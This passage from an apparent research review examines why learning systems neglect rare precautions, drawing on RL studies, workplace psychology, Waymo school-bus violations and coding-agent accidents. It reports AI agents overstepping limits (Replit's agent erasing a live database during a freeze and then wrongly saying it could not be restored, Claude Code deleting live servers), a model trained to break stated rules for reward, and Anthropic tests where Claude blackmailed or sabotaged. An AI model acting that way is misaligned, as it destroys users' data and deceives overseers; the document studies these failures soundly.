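*Tail-Likelihood Reinforcement Learning* (Ramasubramanian, Arora and colleagues, 2026) introduces TailRL, a method for the opposite kind of rare outcome, in which an agent does exceptionally well. Let p(τ) be the probability that an attempt's reward exceeds a threshold τ. For rewards between 0 and 1, ordinary training maximizes the average reward, which equals the average of p(τ) over all thresholds. TailRL maximizes the average of log p(τ), which weights an improvement at each threshold by 1/p(τ). If only 1 attempt in 100 exceeds a threshold, an improvement there has a weight of 100.

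In one experiment, a language model rewrote programs to make them faster. With two ordinary training methods, the model learned to return the original program, which was safe but earned only a moderate reward. More than 98 percent of its programs were correct, but on average even the best of 1,024 attempts was no faster than the original. With TailRL, the best attempt was on average 7.7 times as fast, although a smaller share of the model's programs was correct. Policies trained with TailRL also learned to solve mazes, even when they initially found a shortest path in only about 0.01 percent of attempts.

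TailRL could help in the triggered version of the database example, where skipping the copy after a warning sign always leads to the loss. Copying is then the successful action, and if the agent copies in 1 of 100 such attempts, TailRL gives that success a weight of about 100.

In the routine version, TailRL would make the agent less careful. Suppose a 2,000-minute loss scores 0, a task with neither a loss nor a copy scores 1, and a task with a copy scores 0.9995. An agent that never copies exceeds every threshold with probability 199/200, so the weights are only 1.005 and hardly increase the emphasis on the rare loss. An agent that always copies never exceeds the thresholds above 0.9995, which TailRL heavily penalizes because the logarithm of zero is minus infinity. The policy that maximizes TailRL's objective skips the copy in 10 percent of tasks. It loses an average of 1.9 minutes per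 task, compared with 1 minute for always copying. With groups of 16 attempts, which only approximate the objective, the optimal policy still skips the copy in about 6 percent of tasks.

A mirrored method could instead minimize the average logarithm of the probability of falling below each threshold. The weights for an agent that never copies would then be 200. Ramasubramanian and colleagues didn't test this, and an agent would still learn nothing about the loss from a group without an accident.

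Training can also eliminate a good strategy that the agent already uses occasionally. In *F-GRPO*, Plyusov, Gorbatovski and colleagues (2026) calculated how often a group of attempts contains both successes and failures but misses a rare correct solution. When this happens, training makes the common solutions even more common. Small groups often contain only successes or only failures, and large groups seldom miss the rare solution, so the risk is greatest for medium-sized groups. With groups of eight, their correction raised the chance of solving a math problem at least once in 256 attempts from 64.1 to 70.3 percent. If an agent has two ways to complete a task and only the rare one includes making a copy, ordinary training could eliminate the rare one.

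### Whether data-efficient learners break more safety rules

Reinforcement-learning researchers often count safety violations, so their experiments can test the effect of data efficiency on safety more directly. Two kinds of algorithm, model-based and off-policy, need less data than most. Model-based algorithms learn to predict the results of actions and use the predictions to plan or practice. Off-policy algorithms reuse experience from earlier versions of the agent, whereas on-policy algorithms use only the latest version's experience.

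The database example shows why learning from less data could either increase or reduce neglect of a precaution. Suppose two agents start by copying in half of their tasks. After 50 tasks, each has skipped about 25 copies and has an 88 percent chance of having had no accident. The more efficient agent may already have stopped copying, while the other still copies in almost half of its tasks because it has hardly learned anything. With equal data, the more efficient agent therefore neglects the precaution more, but it should also resume copying sooner after its first accident.

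Practicing on a model's predictions doesn't help before that accident, because a model that has learned only from harmless tasks will predict more harmless tasks. *Towards Safe World Models* (2026) recommends first asking whether such a model's training data include the situations and actions that later decisions will depend on.

Most published comparisons are evidence against the efficiency effect. *Constrained Model-based Reinforcement Learning with Robust Cross-Entropy Method* (2020) compared a model-based learner with conventional algorithms in simulated navigation. In one task, the model-based learner needed about 10,000 steps and a conventional one needed 4 million. The paper reports this as a 40-fold gain, but the figures give 400-fold. Over the first 10,000 steps of training, the conventional algorithms broke the safety rules several orders of magnitude more often than the model-based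 learner.

*Safe Model-Based Reinforcement Learning with an Uncertainty-Aware Reachability Certificate* (2022) also found that model-based algorithms had fewer violations during training, and attributes this to their data efficiency. In *safe-control-gym* (2021), two data-efficient controllers kept violations low with far fewer examples than a conventional learner with a safety layer needed, although all three ended up about equally safe. *Reinforcement Learning with Ensemble Model Predictive Safety Certification* (2024) reports that SQRL, an off-policy algorithm, learned faster than on-policy ones and in most cases had fewer violations than every other method except the paper's own.

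However, some evidence points toward the efficiency effect. *Off-Policy Safe Reinforcement Learning with Constrained Optimistic Exploration* (2026) notes that off-policy algorithms often learn unsafe policies because they underestimate future safety costs. It proposes an off-policy method that corrects these estimates and limits risky exploration.

An algorithm's objective may matter more than how quickly it learns. *Safe Reinforcement Learning by Imagining the Near Future* (2022) compared two data-efficient, model-based algorithms. The one that penalized predicted violations performed at least as well as conventional learners, with a fraction of their violations. The other had more violations because it wasn't designed to avoid them. In *Conservative and Adaptive Penalty for Model-Based Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2021), a model-based learner with a cautious penalty exceeded a simulated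 robot's speed limit in fewer than 2 of 100 training episodes.

Experience in other environments can also make a fast learner careful. In *Cautious Adaptation For Reinforcement Learning in Safety-Critical Settings*, Zhang, Cheung and colleagues (2020) let model-based agents learn about catastrophes in varied environments where failures did no harm. When the agents then adapted to new environments, they earned higher rewards and had fewer failures than agents using strong competing methods.

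These studies don't cleanly test whether efficient learners neglect rare precautions. An efficient learner needs less practice, so it has less time to break rules before becoming competent. The violations also included speeding and collisions, which an untrained agent commits often. In *CRAX*, Tomilin, Boustani and colleagues (2026) compared safe-learning algorithms on simulated robots and called a policy safe if its penalties for violations totaled less than 25 points per episode, so an agent could break some rules many times and still pass. A similarly careless database agent, by contrast, might never encounter its one irreversible task during training.

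### When breaking a stated rule increases the reward

Accidents are rare in the routine version, but the agent may often skip the copy. If software can check whether the agent made the copy, a developer can penalize every omission instead of waiting for a loss.

Shen (2026), in *Shortcuts and Boundaries*, tested this kind of penalty on a language model with 4 billion parameters. The tasks had explicit rules and could always be completed within them, but some ways of breaking them earned more reward. In one type of task, the model could do jobs itself or send them to an outside service, up to a stated limit. Going over the limit let it finish more real work. One version trained only on the task reward, and another also lost a fixed amount of reward if it broke any rule during a task.

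| Result under the restricted limit | Before training | Trained on task reward | Trained with the penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Broke a rule | 27.1% | 75.0% | 8.3% |
| Completed the task without breaking a rule | 72.9% | 25.0% | 91.7% |
| Average work done (maximum 1) | 0.675 | 0.908 | 0.689 |

Training on the task reward made the model more productive and less compliant. A developer who measured only the amount of work would have seen a clear improvement. Under a higher limit, the model trained with the penalty used the extra allowance and did more work than the untrained model.

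Making the conflicting tasks rarer delayed the violations but didn't prevent them. When these tasks made up 25 percent of the training data, the model broke the rules profitably in 97.9 percent of restricted attempts after 128 updates. At an earlier stage, it did so in 18.8 percent, compared with 81.3 percent when all the training tasks had such a conflict.

A penalty changes which policy is best if it exceeds the extra reward from breaking the rule. For the database agent, a penalty above 1 minute is enough. With a penalty of 2 minutes per omission, the rewards favor copying in every group that contains both copies and omissions, even if no accident occurs. However, the developer must know the rule in advance, and the check must be hard to pass without following the rule.

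The penalty also worked on tasks not used in training. In 32 new tasks where the requirements for evidence changed partway through, the model trained with the penalty completed 89.1 percent of attempts without a violation, compared with 53.1 percent for the model trained only on task reward. Both models did all the required work. Adding the penalty after the model had learned to break the rules reduced violations but did not eliminate them.

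### Whether caution survives later training

An agent may learn a precaution and then go through more training that rewards only helpfulness. *Safety Training May Persist Through Helpfulness Optimization in LLM Agents* (Plaut, 2026) tests this with ToolEmu, a set of 144 tasks with simulated tools. Most of the requests are legitimate but require care that the user doesn't mention. For example, a user asks the agent to free as much disk space as possible, and the agent has to infer that it shouldn't delete important files. Such tasks are more similar to the case of an omitted backup copy than the refusal tests are.

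Plaut trained four models with direct preference optimization, which uses pairs of recorded attempts and makes the preferred one more likely. The agent makes no new attempts during this training. Some models trained first on pairs ranked by safety and then on pairs ranked by helpfulness. Others trained only for safety or only for helpfulness.

Before safety training, the models usually acted at the first opportunity. In one task, the user asked for a larger dose of a diabetes drug without saying how much, and a model guessed 1,500 milligrams. After the training, the same model asked the user for the dose.

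On average, 84 percent of the safety gain remained after the later helpfulness training. Zero percent would mean that the models ended up no safer than those trained only for helpfulness, and 100 percent would mean that the later training had no effect on safety. Averages for the four models ranged from 64 to 105 percent, depending on the settings. When the order was reversed, hardly any of the helpfulness gain remained after the safety training.

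This contrasts with the experiments of Hsiung and colleagues, in which later fine-tuning removed much of a model's tendency to refuse harmful requests. Plaut suggests that careful and helpful behavior may overlap more in agents. For example, asking about an unclear dose is safe and fairly helpful. The habit of making a backup copy may be easier to lose, since the copy never makes an ordinary task go better. The helpfulness training also didn't penalize agents specifically for taking longer. Plaut couldn't rule out that this training was ineffective, and the study covers only one benchmark and four fairly small models.

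Across all the training configurations, the safer models were still generally less helpful. Even training for safety and helpfulness at once didn't produce a model that was good at both, although the data included attempts that were both safe and helpful.

### Instructions distilled from successful tasks

Agents can also learn from success without changing their parameters, by reading skills that a developer or another model has distilled from records of successful tasks. A few records can be enough to write a skill, so this way of learning is very data-efficient.

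Zhang, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Can Benign Skills Induce Misaligned Behavior in LLM Agents?*, tested how such skills affect safety. The skills came from harmless tasks and contained no harmful instructions. The team gave them to five language models on three benchmarks, which covered simulated household work, online tools and computer use. Each harmless request had a harmful counterpart. Without skills, for example, one agent refused to put a cellphone in a microwave, but with them it put the phone in and turned the microwave on, although it had recognized the danger.

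On average, skills raised accuracy on the harmless tasks by 10.3 percentage points. They also raised the share of harmful requests in which the agent took an unsafe action by 10.3 points, and that share rose for every model on every benchmark. Instructions written by experts raised accuracy by 8.7 points and that share by 12.7 points.

In a comparison of matched attempts, 50 of the 151 that were safe without skills became unsafe with them, while 11 of the 165 unsafe ones became safe. In 24 of the 50, the agent did something unsafe but failed to complete the harmful task, so counting only completed harmful tasks would have missed much of the change.

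The problem got worse when the team had the agents practice harmless tasks and revised the skills over 100 rounds, keeping changes that improved performance on such tasks. Accuracy rose by another 9.6 points, and unsafe actions rose by 4.9 points. The process didn't measure safety, so it didn't favor instructions that told the agent when to stop.

The effect depended on how relevant and practical the skills were. Agents took unsafe actions in 53.4 percent of cases with skills that matched the request, compared with 43.4 percent with randomly chosen skills and 39.1 percent with unrelated text of the same length. In a separate test with one model, Qwen3-30B, removing the step-by-step procedures from the skills reduced unsafe actions by 8 to 19 percentage points.

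The team used the same model to compare skills with the raw records they came from, and to test a check that runs before each action. The table shows how often the model acted unsafely on harmful requests.

| Benchmark | No skills | Raw records | Distilled skills | Distilled skills with check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Household work | 71.3% | 70.7% | 86.7% | 44.0% |
| Online tools | 22.8% | 24.8% | 30.7% | 6.9% |
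| Computer use | 53.8% | 60.0% | 66.2% | 20.0% |

Distilled skills led to more unsafe actions than the raw records on all three benchmarks, even though both described the same successful tasks. Distillation changed the length, structure and wording at once, so the experiment doesn't show which change was responsible. The skills may have led to more unsafe actions because they are written as instructions for the next case rather than as a description of a past one.

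The check examined each proposed action in light of the request and the earlier steps, and ended the task if it classified the action as unsafe. It reduced unsafe actions by 24 to 46 points. Accuracy on harmless tasks fell by 3 to 8 points but stayed higher than without skills. The check still missed many unsafe actions, especially in household work.

The study tested how agents handle harmful requests, not whether they omit precautions, so it doesn't show that skills make agents skip backup copies. An agent could overlook the harmful purpose of a request and still follow every safety step in its instructions. But distillation could remove a precaution directly. Even if every record includes the step of making a backup copy, an editor who keeps only changes that improve speed or success on ordinary tasks has a reason to delete that step.

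A check before each action could catch that omission by requiring a recent copy before any irreversible change. It would have to detect missing steps as well as harmful ones, and in the routine version it would have to require the copy every time. The check in the study ended the task, but this one would not need to, because the agent could make the copy and continue.

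## What is seen in workplaces, driverless cars and coding agents

In the late 1990s, most buyers of new cars in Israel paid extra for a radio with a detachable front panel. The radio is little use to a thief without its panel, so owners can protect it by taking the panel with them when they park. Plonsky, Roth and Erev (2021), in *Underweighting of rare events in social interactions*, cite a 2006 study by Yechiam and colleagues in which most owners stopped taking the panel with them after two weeks.

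The owners had paid for the protection, so they presumably thought theft was worth guarding against. In two weeks they had time to find out how annoying the panel is, but they can't have learned much about the risk. Someone who parks twice a day parks 28 times in two weeks, and by the rule of three, 28 parkings without a theft are compatible with a theft rate of up to 11 percent per parking. If the panel was off each time, the owners learned even less, because removing it may have kept thieves away.

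### Protective equipment at work

Zohar and Erev (2007), in *On the difficulty of promoting workers' safety behaviour*, note that during routine work, whether people behave safely depends largely on what their supervisors reward and punish, even though the workers themselves are the ones who get hurt. They argue that workers give too little weight to consequences that come late (such as hearing loss from a noisy machine), that are rare or uncertain (such as a metal splinter in the eye), or that affect other people.

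Ignorance of the danger doesn't seem to be the main problem. According to Plonsky and colleagues, workers whose supervisors don't enforce the rules often don't wear protective equipment, even if they overestimate the risk. Barron and Ursino's students also pressed the risky button even though they overestimated a loss. In the field studies, people also skipped precautions when they could lose an eye or a car radio instead of a few points, and when they knew about the danger before they started.

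However, observers in a workplace can't hold everything else constant. Safety steps are often a nuisance, and a worker may skip one because it takes more effort than expected. Medical Xpress (2023) reports research led by the psychologist James Beck, who found that people roughly match their caution to the danger. In very dangerous surroundings they take enough safety steps to offset the risk, but in moderately dangerous ones they take only a moderate number, which is too few. Workers could therefore neglect a precaution even when they correctly judge how likely an accident is.

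People also forget precautions. Trafikverket's *Seat Belt Reminders*, from the Swedish transport administration, describes a 1999 study of drivers who didn't wear seat belts. Most of them were in favor of belts, and only 2.5 percent were really opposed. They usually explained that they were only making a short trip or that they had forgotten. A short trip is less dangerous than a long one, so the first explanation could reflect either a sensible judgment or an underweighted risk, but forgetting involves no judgment about risk. The ILO Encyclopaedia (2011) takes a similar view of routine work, in which people seldom think about hazards in advance: "they run risks, but they do not take them".

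Other people's behavior matters too, both because workers imitate each other and because careless colleagues can make care less worthwhile. Plonsky and colleagues describe a game for four players in which a reckless choice has a 98 percent chance of gaining 1 point and a 2 percent chance of losing 60, for an average loss of 0.22. A responsible choice loses nothing as long as all four players are responsible. If anyone is reckless, the responsible players also have a 2 percent chance of losing 60, so they lose 1.2 points on average. Once one player is reckless, the others do better on average by being reckless as well. Players knew all the odds and made the reckless choice 91 percent of the time. On a building site where colleagues leave tools on the scaffolding, a careful worker may likewise conclude that care doesn't help much.

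If experience makes people less cautious, accidents should become more common as a job goes on. ISHN's *Why workplace accidents often happen late in projects* reports that the journalist Neil Swidey concluded from workplace data that the danger is greater late in a project than on the first day, contrary to what he had expected. But Canadian injury records show that people in their first month in a job get hurt about three times as often as those with more than a year in the job. New workers lack skill and experienced ones may lack caution, so the overall accident rate can't show how much either contributes.

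### Near misses that look like successes

Workplaces also produce near misses, in which only luck prevented a loss. A learner that treated near misses as evidence of danger would need fewer accidents to learn from. Suppose a database agent has done 50 tasks without making backups, and in two of them it deleted a table that a colleague happened to have copied. Laplace's rule puts the risk of a loss in the next task at 1/52 if those two tasks count as harmless, and at 3/52 if they count as losses.

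People often count near misses as harmless. In 2008, Dillon and Tinsley asked students and NASA staff to rate the manager of a space mission. The manager's decisions were the same in every version, but the mission succeeded, failed or escaped failure by luck. Managers whose missions escaped by luck got about the same ratings as those whose missions succeeded. In further experiments, people who knew about earlier near misses made riskier choices than people who didn't, because the near misses made the situation feel safer.

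Insulating foam had come off the space shuttle during many launches without causing a disaster, and NASA engineers mistakenly came to treat it as a maintenance problem. In 2003, a piece of foam broke the edge of Columbia's wing during launch, and the shuttle disintegrated on its return, killing all seven astronauts.

In hurricane experiments published in 2012, Tinsley, Dillon and Cronin found that people became less cautious after hearing that earlier storms had done no damage. The effect disappeared or reversed when descriptions of those storms drew attention to how close they had come to causing damage. Experience without a loss can therefore weaken or strengthen a precaution, depending on whether the learner records how the loss was avoided.

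### The curse of rarity in driving

Developers of driverless cars have far more data than any worker, but most of it shows uneventful driving. In 2024, Henry Liu and Shuo Feng called this problem the "curse of rarity". Dangerous events are rare and can arise from many combinations of road, weather and traffic, so most of the data contain almost no information about them. A neural network trains on random batches of this data, and the dangerous moments in a batch determine how its behavior around danger should change. Most batches contain none, so the estimated change is very noisy and the network needs an enormous number of examples.

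Testing has the same difficulty. In the United States, about 1.1 people die in traffic for every 100 million miles driven. Researchers at the RAND Corporation calculated in 2016 that a driverless fleet would have to drive about 275 million miles without a death to show with 95 percent confidence that it was safer than that. Strictly speaking, the count starts again after any important software change.

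Researchers can reduce the problem by simulating dangerous situations more often, as Frank and colleagues did with network failures. In 2023, Feng, Liu and colleagues reported a method that removes uneventful moments from the training data, leaving only the critical ones. Their simulated traffic put a driverless car in difficult situations often enough to make safety tests 1,000 to 100,000 times faster.

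### Robotaxis that drove past stopped school buses

American drivers must stop for a school bus that has its red lights flashing and its stop arm out, and wait until the signals end. Stopping is a triggered precaution, because the signals are easy to see but drivers seldom encounter them. Waymo's driverless taxis repeatedly failed to do this properly in the school year that began in August 2025, although Waymo had an exceptional amount of data. Its cars had driven more than 100 million miles by July 2025 and were adding about 2 million a week, according to *Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus* (2025) by the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US regulator for car safety.

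That document opened the first federal investigation, in October 2025. It describes a Waymo car in Atlanta that came out of a side street, stopped beside a school bus, and then drove around the front of it, close to children getting off. Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026) reports that a Waymo car in Austin stopped and then drove on while a student was still crossing the street.

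Waymo explained the cause in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025). The software had a rule to stay out of the way of priority vehicles, including school buses. A release dated 20 August 2025 changed how the software predicted other road users' behavior. After that, it sometimes calculated that a car waiting for a school bus was blocking the bus, and the car drove on to clear the way.

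The cars had therefore recognized the bus and begun to take the precaution before a second rule overrode it. Since the system clearly had a response to school buses, the missing-case effect in its simplest form is an unlikely explanation. The fault lay in a conflict between two exceptions, so it doesn't look like the simplicity effect either. But the conflict may have been rare in the data. If a car met a stopped bus on 1 trip in 200 and seemed to block it in 1 of 200 such meetings, both would occur on only 1 trip in 40,000. Even a very large dataset can contain few examples of a particular combination, and a software change can suddenly make that combination more common.

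### How often it happened

Waymo linked the fault to 12 citations, all between 25 September and 14 November 2025, and to no collisions. At 2 million miles a week, the cars drove about 15 million miles in that time, so they received roughly one such citation per 1.2 million miles. The true number of violations was higher, since the Austin school district alone had documented 19 by late November, using cameras mounted on buses.

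Distance is a poor measure of exposure here, because a car can't make this mistake where there is no bus. According to Education Week (2026), Waymo says its cars meet school buses thousands of times a week. If that means at least 2,000 a week, then at most about 1 meeting in 1,200 led to one of the 12 citations. NHTSA asked in its *Information Request ID PE25013-1* (2025) how many times each car had encountered a stopped bus, which would allow a proper calculation. Waymo was also asked for similar counts in a related investigation into school zones, but the answers are blank in the public copy of its reply.

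Human drivers also break this law often, an estimated 42 million times a year according to Education Week. Americans drive about 3.3 trillion miles a year, so they commit about one violation every 80,000 miles, roughly 15 times the rate of Waymo's citations. But the estimate for human drivers includes violations that went unpunished, and much human driving is on highways where school buses don't stop. The comparison gives no reason to think the robotaxis were worse than people, but it isn't good enough to measure how much better they were.

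### Whether the fix worked

Waymo installed new software in all affected cars between 5 and 17 November 2025 and recalled 3,067 vehicles in December. The new version no longer prioritized clearing the way over staying stopped for a school bus. Carrier Management (2025) reports five incidents in Austin in November, after Waymo had told the district about updates. Some of those cars may not have had the new software yet, but school officials pointed to at least three incidents after 17 November, when every affected car had it (The Washington Times, 2025).

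The district also lent Waymo staff seven buses of different makes for a four-hour test in a parking lot. A district official said two or three more violations followed. Collecting more examples of the rare case, the obvious remedy for a shortage of them, was not immediately enough here, although four hours in a parking lot lacks most of what happens on a real street.

An incident in Austin on 12 January 2026 had a different cause. According to the National Transportation Safety Board's preliminary account, *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), a Waymo car was the first vehicle to stop for a school bus. The car then sent a remote worker in Michigan the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" The worker answered "No", and the car drove past the extended stop arms. Five human drivers also passed the bus, and nobody was hurt.

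Asking for help is a sensible precaution when a system can't classify something with confidence. In this case, though, the car would have been safer if it had ignored the answer or hadn't asked. More demonstrations of school buses might have made the question unnecessary, but they wouldn't have made the worker's answer more accurate.

In November 2026, NHTSA opened a new inquiry into 2,895 Waymo vehicles to find out whether the recall had fixed the problem. Claims Journal reports that most of the incidents under review happened after November 2025, when every affected car already had the new software. Waymo says it has received no school-bus citation since March 2026 (St-Pierre, 2026, *La NHTSA ouvre une nouvelle enquête sur Waymo pour des infractions*). That is encouraging, but schools were closed for part of that period, and a violation leads to a citation only if someone records it.

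Two further NHTSA recall notices concern Waymo cars in other rare conditions. The cars could slow down and then drive into standing water on faster roads, or enter closed construction zones on freeways without slowing. Waymo first responded to the flooding problem by limiting where and when the cars drove in bad weather, and after the construction-zone problem it restricted freeway driving, according to the second notice. This is like telling the database agent not to delete anything until it has learned when to make a copy. The restriction is a drawback in every ordinary case, but it doesn't depend on the car recognizing the dangerous one.

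Waymo's record shows that a system trained on abundant data can still miss a rare precaution. We can't tell whether a more data-efficient system would have done better or worse, because no comparable fleet has learned from less data. Waymo also hasn't published how many stopped school buses its training data contained, or which parts of its cars' behavior around them were learned and which were written as rules.

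### Coding agents that deleted data

Something close to the database example has happened with a coding agent. In July 2025, Jason Lemkin, who runs SaaStr, a community for software company founders, was building an application with Replit's agent. He had declared a freeze, during which the agent was to change nothing without his permission, but it ran a command that erased a live database with records on about 1,200 executives and a similar number of companies. The agent then told him that the data couldn't be restored, but the restore function worked when he tried it.

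Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, acknowledged that an agent working in development had deleted production data (Feng, Xiong and colleagues, *V³AST-Bench*, 2026). The agent had been explicitly told to ask for permission but didn't, so a lack of information can't be the whole explanation. It could delete the data only because Replit had not separated the test database from the live one, which the company later promised to do. Lemkin's posts quote the agent as saying that it had panicked, but a language model writes such an explanation after the event, so it is weak evidence about the cause.

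The second case involved no such instruction. In early 2026, Alexey Grigorev, who runs the online course platform DataTalks.Club, was using Anthropic's Claude Code to move a website to Amazon's servers. The agent used Terraform, a program that creates and removes servers according to a stored list. While cleaning up duplicates, it worked from an old list that included the live course platform and ran a command that deleted everything on the list. This erased the database and its automatic backups, and Amazon's support staff took about a day to recover the data.

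Grigorev wrote that he had relied too much on the agent and had let it run such commands without reviewing what they would remove. Nobody had told the agent to make a separate copy first, and it didn't do so on its own, although its training data almost certainly included many warnings about that command. But it may have identified everything it was removing as a duplicate. In that case, it misread the situation rather than deciding that a copy was unnecessary. A person who made the same mistake might also have skipped the copy.

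A smaller accident happened in July 2025, when Anuraag Gupta, a product manager, asked Google's Gemini CLI to move some files into a new folder. By his reconstruction, the command to create the folder failed, but the agent continued without checking that the folder existed, and each file it moved overwrote the one before. This routine check would have taken one short command, though it is unnecessary almost every time. The files were only Gupta's own experiments, and his reconstruction relies partly on what the agent told him.

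In all three cases, the developers have not published the data from which the agent learned to handle deletions, so the accounts do not test the missing-case effect or the efficiency effect.

Accident reports also leave out the tasks that went well. If agents caused ten publicized deletions, the newspaper stories would be the same whether the agents had done 1,000 dangerous tasks, which would make them reckless, or 10 million, which would make them more careful than most people. Users are also more likely to write about an agent that ignored an order than about one that was never given any, so the share of published cases in which an agent disobeyed an instruction is a poor guide to how often agents disobey.

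### Tests that count safe runs

A benchmark can show how many runs were safe, a number that is otherwise missing. Feng and colleagues built 212 software tasks, each with a trap that could lead an agent to cause harm, for instance by deleting protected data. Each task has a twin without the trap. If an agent fails the twin, the researchers leave the pair out of its safety score, because the agent may have avoided harm only by being unable to do the work. Programs check what happened to the files and databases instead of relying on the agent's report.

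The team tested 11 models with five kinds of supporting software in 86,496 trials. Claude Opus 4.8, running in Claude Code, completed 92.0 percent of the harmless twins but caused harm in 20.9 percent of the tasks with a trap. Some agents noticed a danger and still went ahead, as Lemkin's agent did after he had told it to stop. Agents with similar scores on the twins differed a lot in how often they caused harm, so general skill at the work doesn't determine how careful an agent is.

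These percentages don't estimate how often agents cause damage in ordinary use, because every task contains a trap. The researchers first tried each task on a small model and normally kept it only if that model fell into the trap. This makes the tasks useful for comparing agents but harder than a random selection.

When designing the benchmark's tasks, the team rejected any in which the safe way of working took more effort than the harmful one. This makes the results easier to interpret, since an agent can't cause harm merely by saving time. But making a backup takes extra time, so the benchmark doesn't test the choice that the database agent faces.

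## Studies that try to make rare precautions stick

Studies that try to fix the neglect of rare precautions also test what causes it. If adding irreversible tasks to an agent's data fixes the neglect, the cause was that the data lacked such cases. If only changing the agent's rewards or prior fixes it, the cause is how the agent learns.

These experiments have limitations. Telling a learner the rule can make up for cases it has never seen, even though its data hasn't changed. The number of added cases also matters, because a learner that prefers short policies may need several.

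### Warnings that compete with experience

The simplest remedy is to state the danger. *The effect of safe experience on a warnings' impact* (Barron, Leider and Stack, 2008) tested whether the timing of a warning matters. In the first experiment, 62 students chose 100 times between two buttons. One always paid 10 cents, while the other paid 13 cents but had a 1 in 1,000 chance of losing $15. One group read about this risk before starting, and the other read about it after 50 rounds, along with a note that it had applied from the beginning.

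The researchers excluded the four students who lost the $15. By the start of the second half, all the others had read the same warning and played 50 rounds without a loss, so an ideal reasoner would have behaved the same in both groups from then on. But in that half, the students who got the warning late chose the risky button 19 percent more often. The difference was not statistically significant by the usual standard, although the paper's later experiments support it. Those experiments suggest that people give an early warning more weight, and that it also leads them to make safe first choices, which they then tend to repeat. The risky button paid slightly more on average, so the students who ignored the warning weren't necessarily making a mistake.

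Barron and colleagues also cite cisapride, a drug for digestive problems. After the US Food and Drug Administration ordered a strong warning in 1995, use fell by 17 percent among new patients and rose by 2 percent among people who had taken it before. The repeat users may have continued partly because they knew the drug helped them, and not only because it hadn't harmed them.

In three experiments reported in *Super‐Underweighting of Rare Events with Repeated Descriptive Summaries* (Yechiam, Rakow and Newell, 2015), people repeatedly received summaries of past outcomes. They underweighted rare losses more than they did without summaries, even though the summaries included those losses. A likely reason is that people respond to how often something goes wrong, and a summary of 100 rounds with one loss mostly shows rounds in which nothing did.

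An article from the University of New South Wales (UNSW, 2015) describes a similar result from a simulated world with three villages. In each of 400 rounds, participants chose where to live. One village was safe but earned few points. Another earned more, but in 10 of every 100 rounds a disaster hit a small share of its homes. The third had a disaster only once in 100 rounds. Reports of disasters in all the villages, not just their own, made participants more willing to take the risk.

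The wording of a warning may therefore matter more than how often people see it. *Broad Bracketing for Low Probability Events* (Chaudhry, Hand and Kunreuther, 2020) studies warnings that give the chance of a loss over a long period, for instance to persuade people to buy flood insurance. A 1 in 200 chance per task sounds small, but the chance of at least one irreversible task is 63 percent over 200 tasks and 99 percent over 1,000. The paper also raises the problem that people often ignore stated odds once they have experience of their own.

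In these experiments people had the information they needed, so the missing-case effect can't account for all of the neglect.

### Teaching models why a rule matters

Developers can also give a language model the rule in words and let it reason about how to apply it. OpenAI's *Deliberative alignment* (2024) was an early example. The method starts with a reasoning model trained without safety data. The model receives harmful and borderline requests along with the relevant safety policy, and writes out its reasoning before it answers. The developers then remove the policy from the input and train the model on the reasoning and answers, so it has to learn the policy's content. Finally, they train it with reinforcement learning, using a grader that has access to the policy.

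One of OpenAI's arguments for the method was that a model that sees only labeled examples has to work out the rule behind them, which takes many examples and leaves the rule's boundaries unclear. o1, which was trained with the method, did better than the older GPT-4o both at refusing harmful requests and at answering harmless ones. However, o1 was also a stronger reasoner in general, so the comparison doesn't show how much of the improvement came from learning the policies.

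*Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) reports a more controlled comparison from Anthropic. The researchers tested the model Claude Sonnet 4 in fictional situations where it could reach its goal by blackmailing someone, sabotaging research or framing someone for a crime. They then trained it further on different datasets, measuring the size of each in tokens (words or parts of words).

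| Further training | Size of dataset | Misbehavior in the tests |
|---|---|---|
| None | none | 22% |
| Similar situations, right action shown | 30 million tokens | 15% |
| Similar situations, right action with ethical reasoning | about 29 million tokens | about 3% |
| The same, more examples | about 85 million tokens | about 1% |
| Advice to users who face an ethical dilemma | 3 million tokens | about 1% |

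The team traces the original misbehavior to a missing case in the training data. Nearly all of the model's safety training had consisted of chats without tools, so when it had to act as an agent, it fell back on what it had learned from ordinary text, including stories about badly behaved AI. But the model lacked more than examples of what to do, since about 10,000 demonstrations of the right action in very similar situations removed only a third of the misbehavior, while demonstrations that also gave reasons removed most of it.

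The reasons may not be the only difference between the two datasets. The researchers got similar results when they cut each dataset to 8,000 demonstrations. But answers with more reasoning could still differ in length and style, which can affect fine-tuning.

In the advice dataset, the user faces the dilemma and the model only comments on it. The most important step in making this dataset was having a model rewrite each answer to fit Anthropic's written principles. Without the rewriting, the misbehavior rate was 19 percent. Training on the advice also improved results on a broader set of safety tests. By contrast, training on demonstrations that resembled the original tests raised scores on those tests but did not improve behavior in others. Similarly, an agent trained on thousands of examples of copying a table before deleting it might pass every test with tables and still overwrite a disk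 without copying it first.

Kutasov and colleagues also trained models on documents about the principles and on stories about AI systems that behave well. In one experiment, this lowered the blackmail rate from 65 to 19 percent, and the improvement lasted through later reinforcement learning. But that reinforcement learning rewarded harmless behavior, so it was an easier test of persistence than Plaut's helpfulness training.

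None of the experiments tested a tedious step that almost never matters, such as making a backup. Refusing to blackmail someone is also a different kind of precaution, because a model that understands why blackmail is wrong has a reason to refuse every time. An agent can understand why backups exist and still think a particular backup is unnecessary.

In October 2026, OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* reorganized the company's guidelines for model behavior around five values, so that models can judge situations their instructions don't cover. According to 凤凰网's *OpenAI重构AI模型指南* (2026), a Chinese news report based on Reuters, OpenAI's current models don't yet fully follow the new guidelines, and the company is exploring training methods to help them absorb the principles.

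### Small penalties for every omission

Another remedy is to make the consequence frequent rather than change the learner's information. When Kahneman and Tversky asked people in 1979 to choose between a sure loss of 5 and a 1 in 1,000 chance of losing 5,000, only 20 percent took the gamble. Erev notes that this seems to favor rare but severe fines. But when fines are rare, people who break a rule many times usually experience no fine, and they become less cautious. Erev and his colleagues therefore recommend gentle enforcement, with small penalties for almost every violation.

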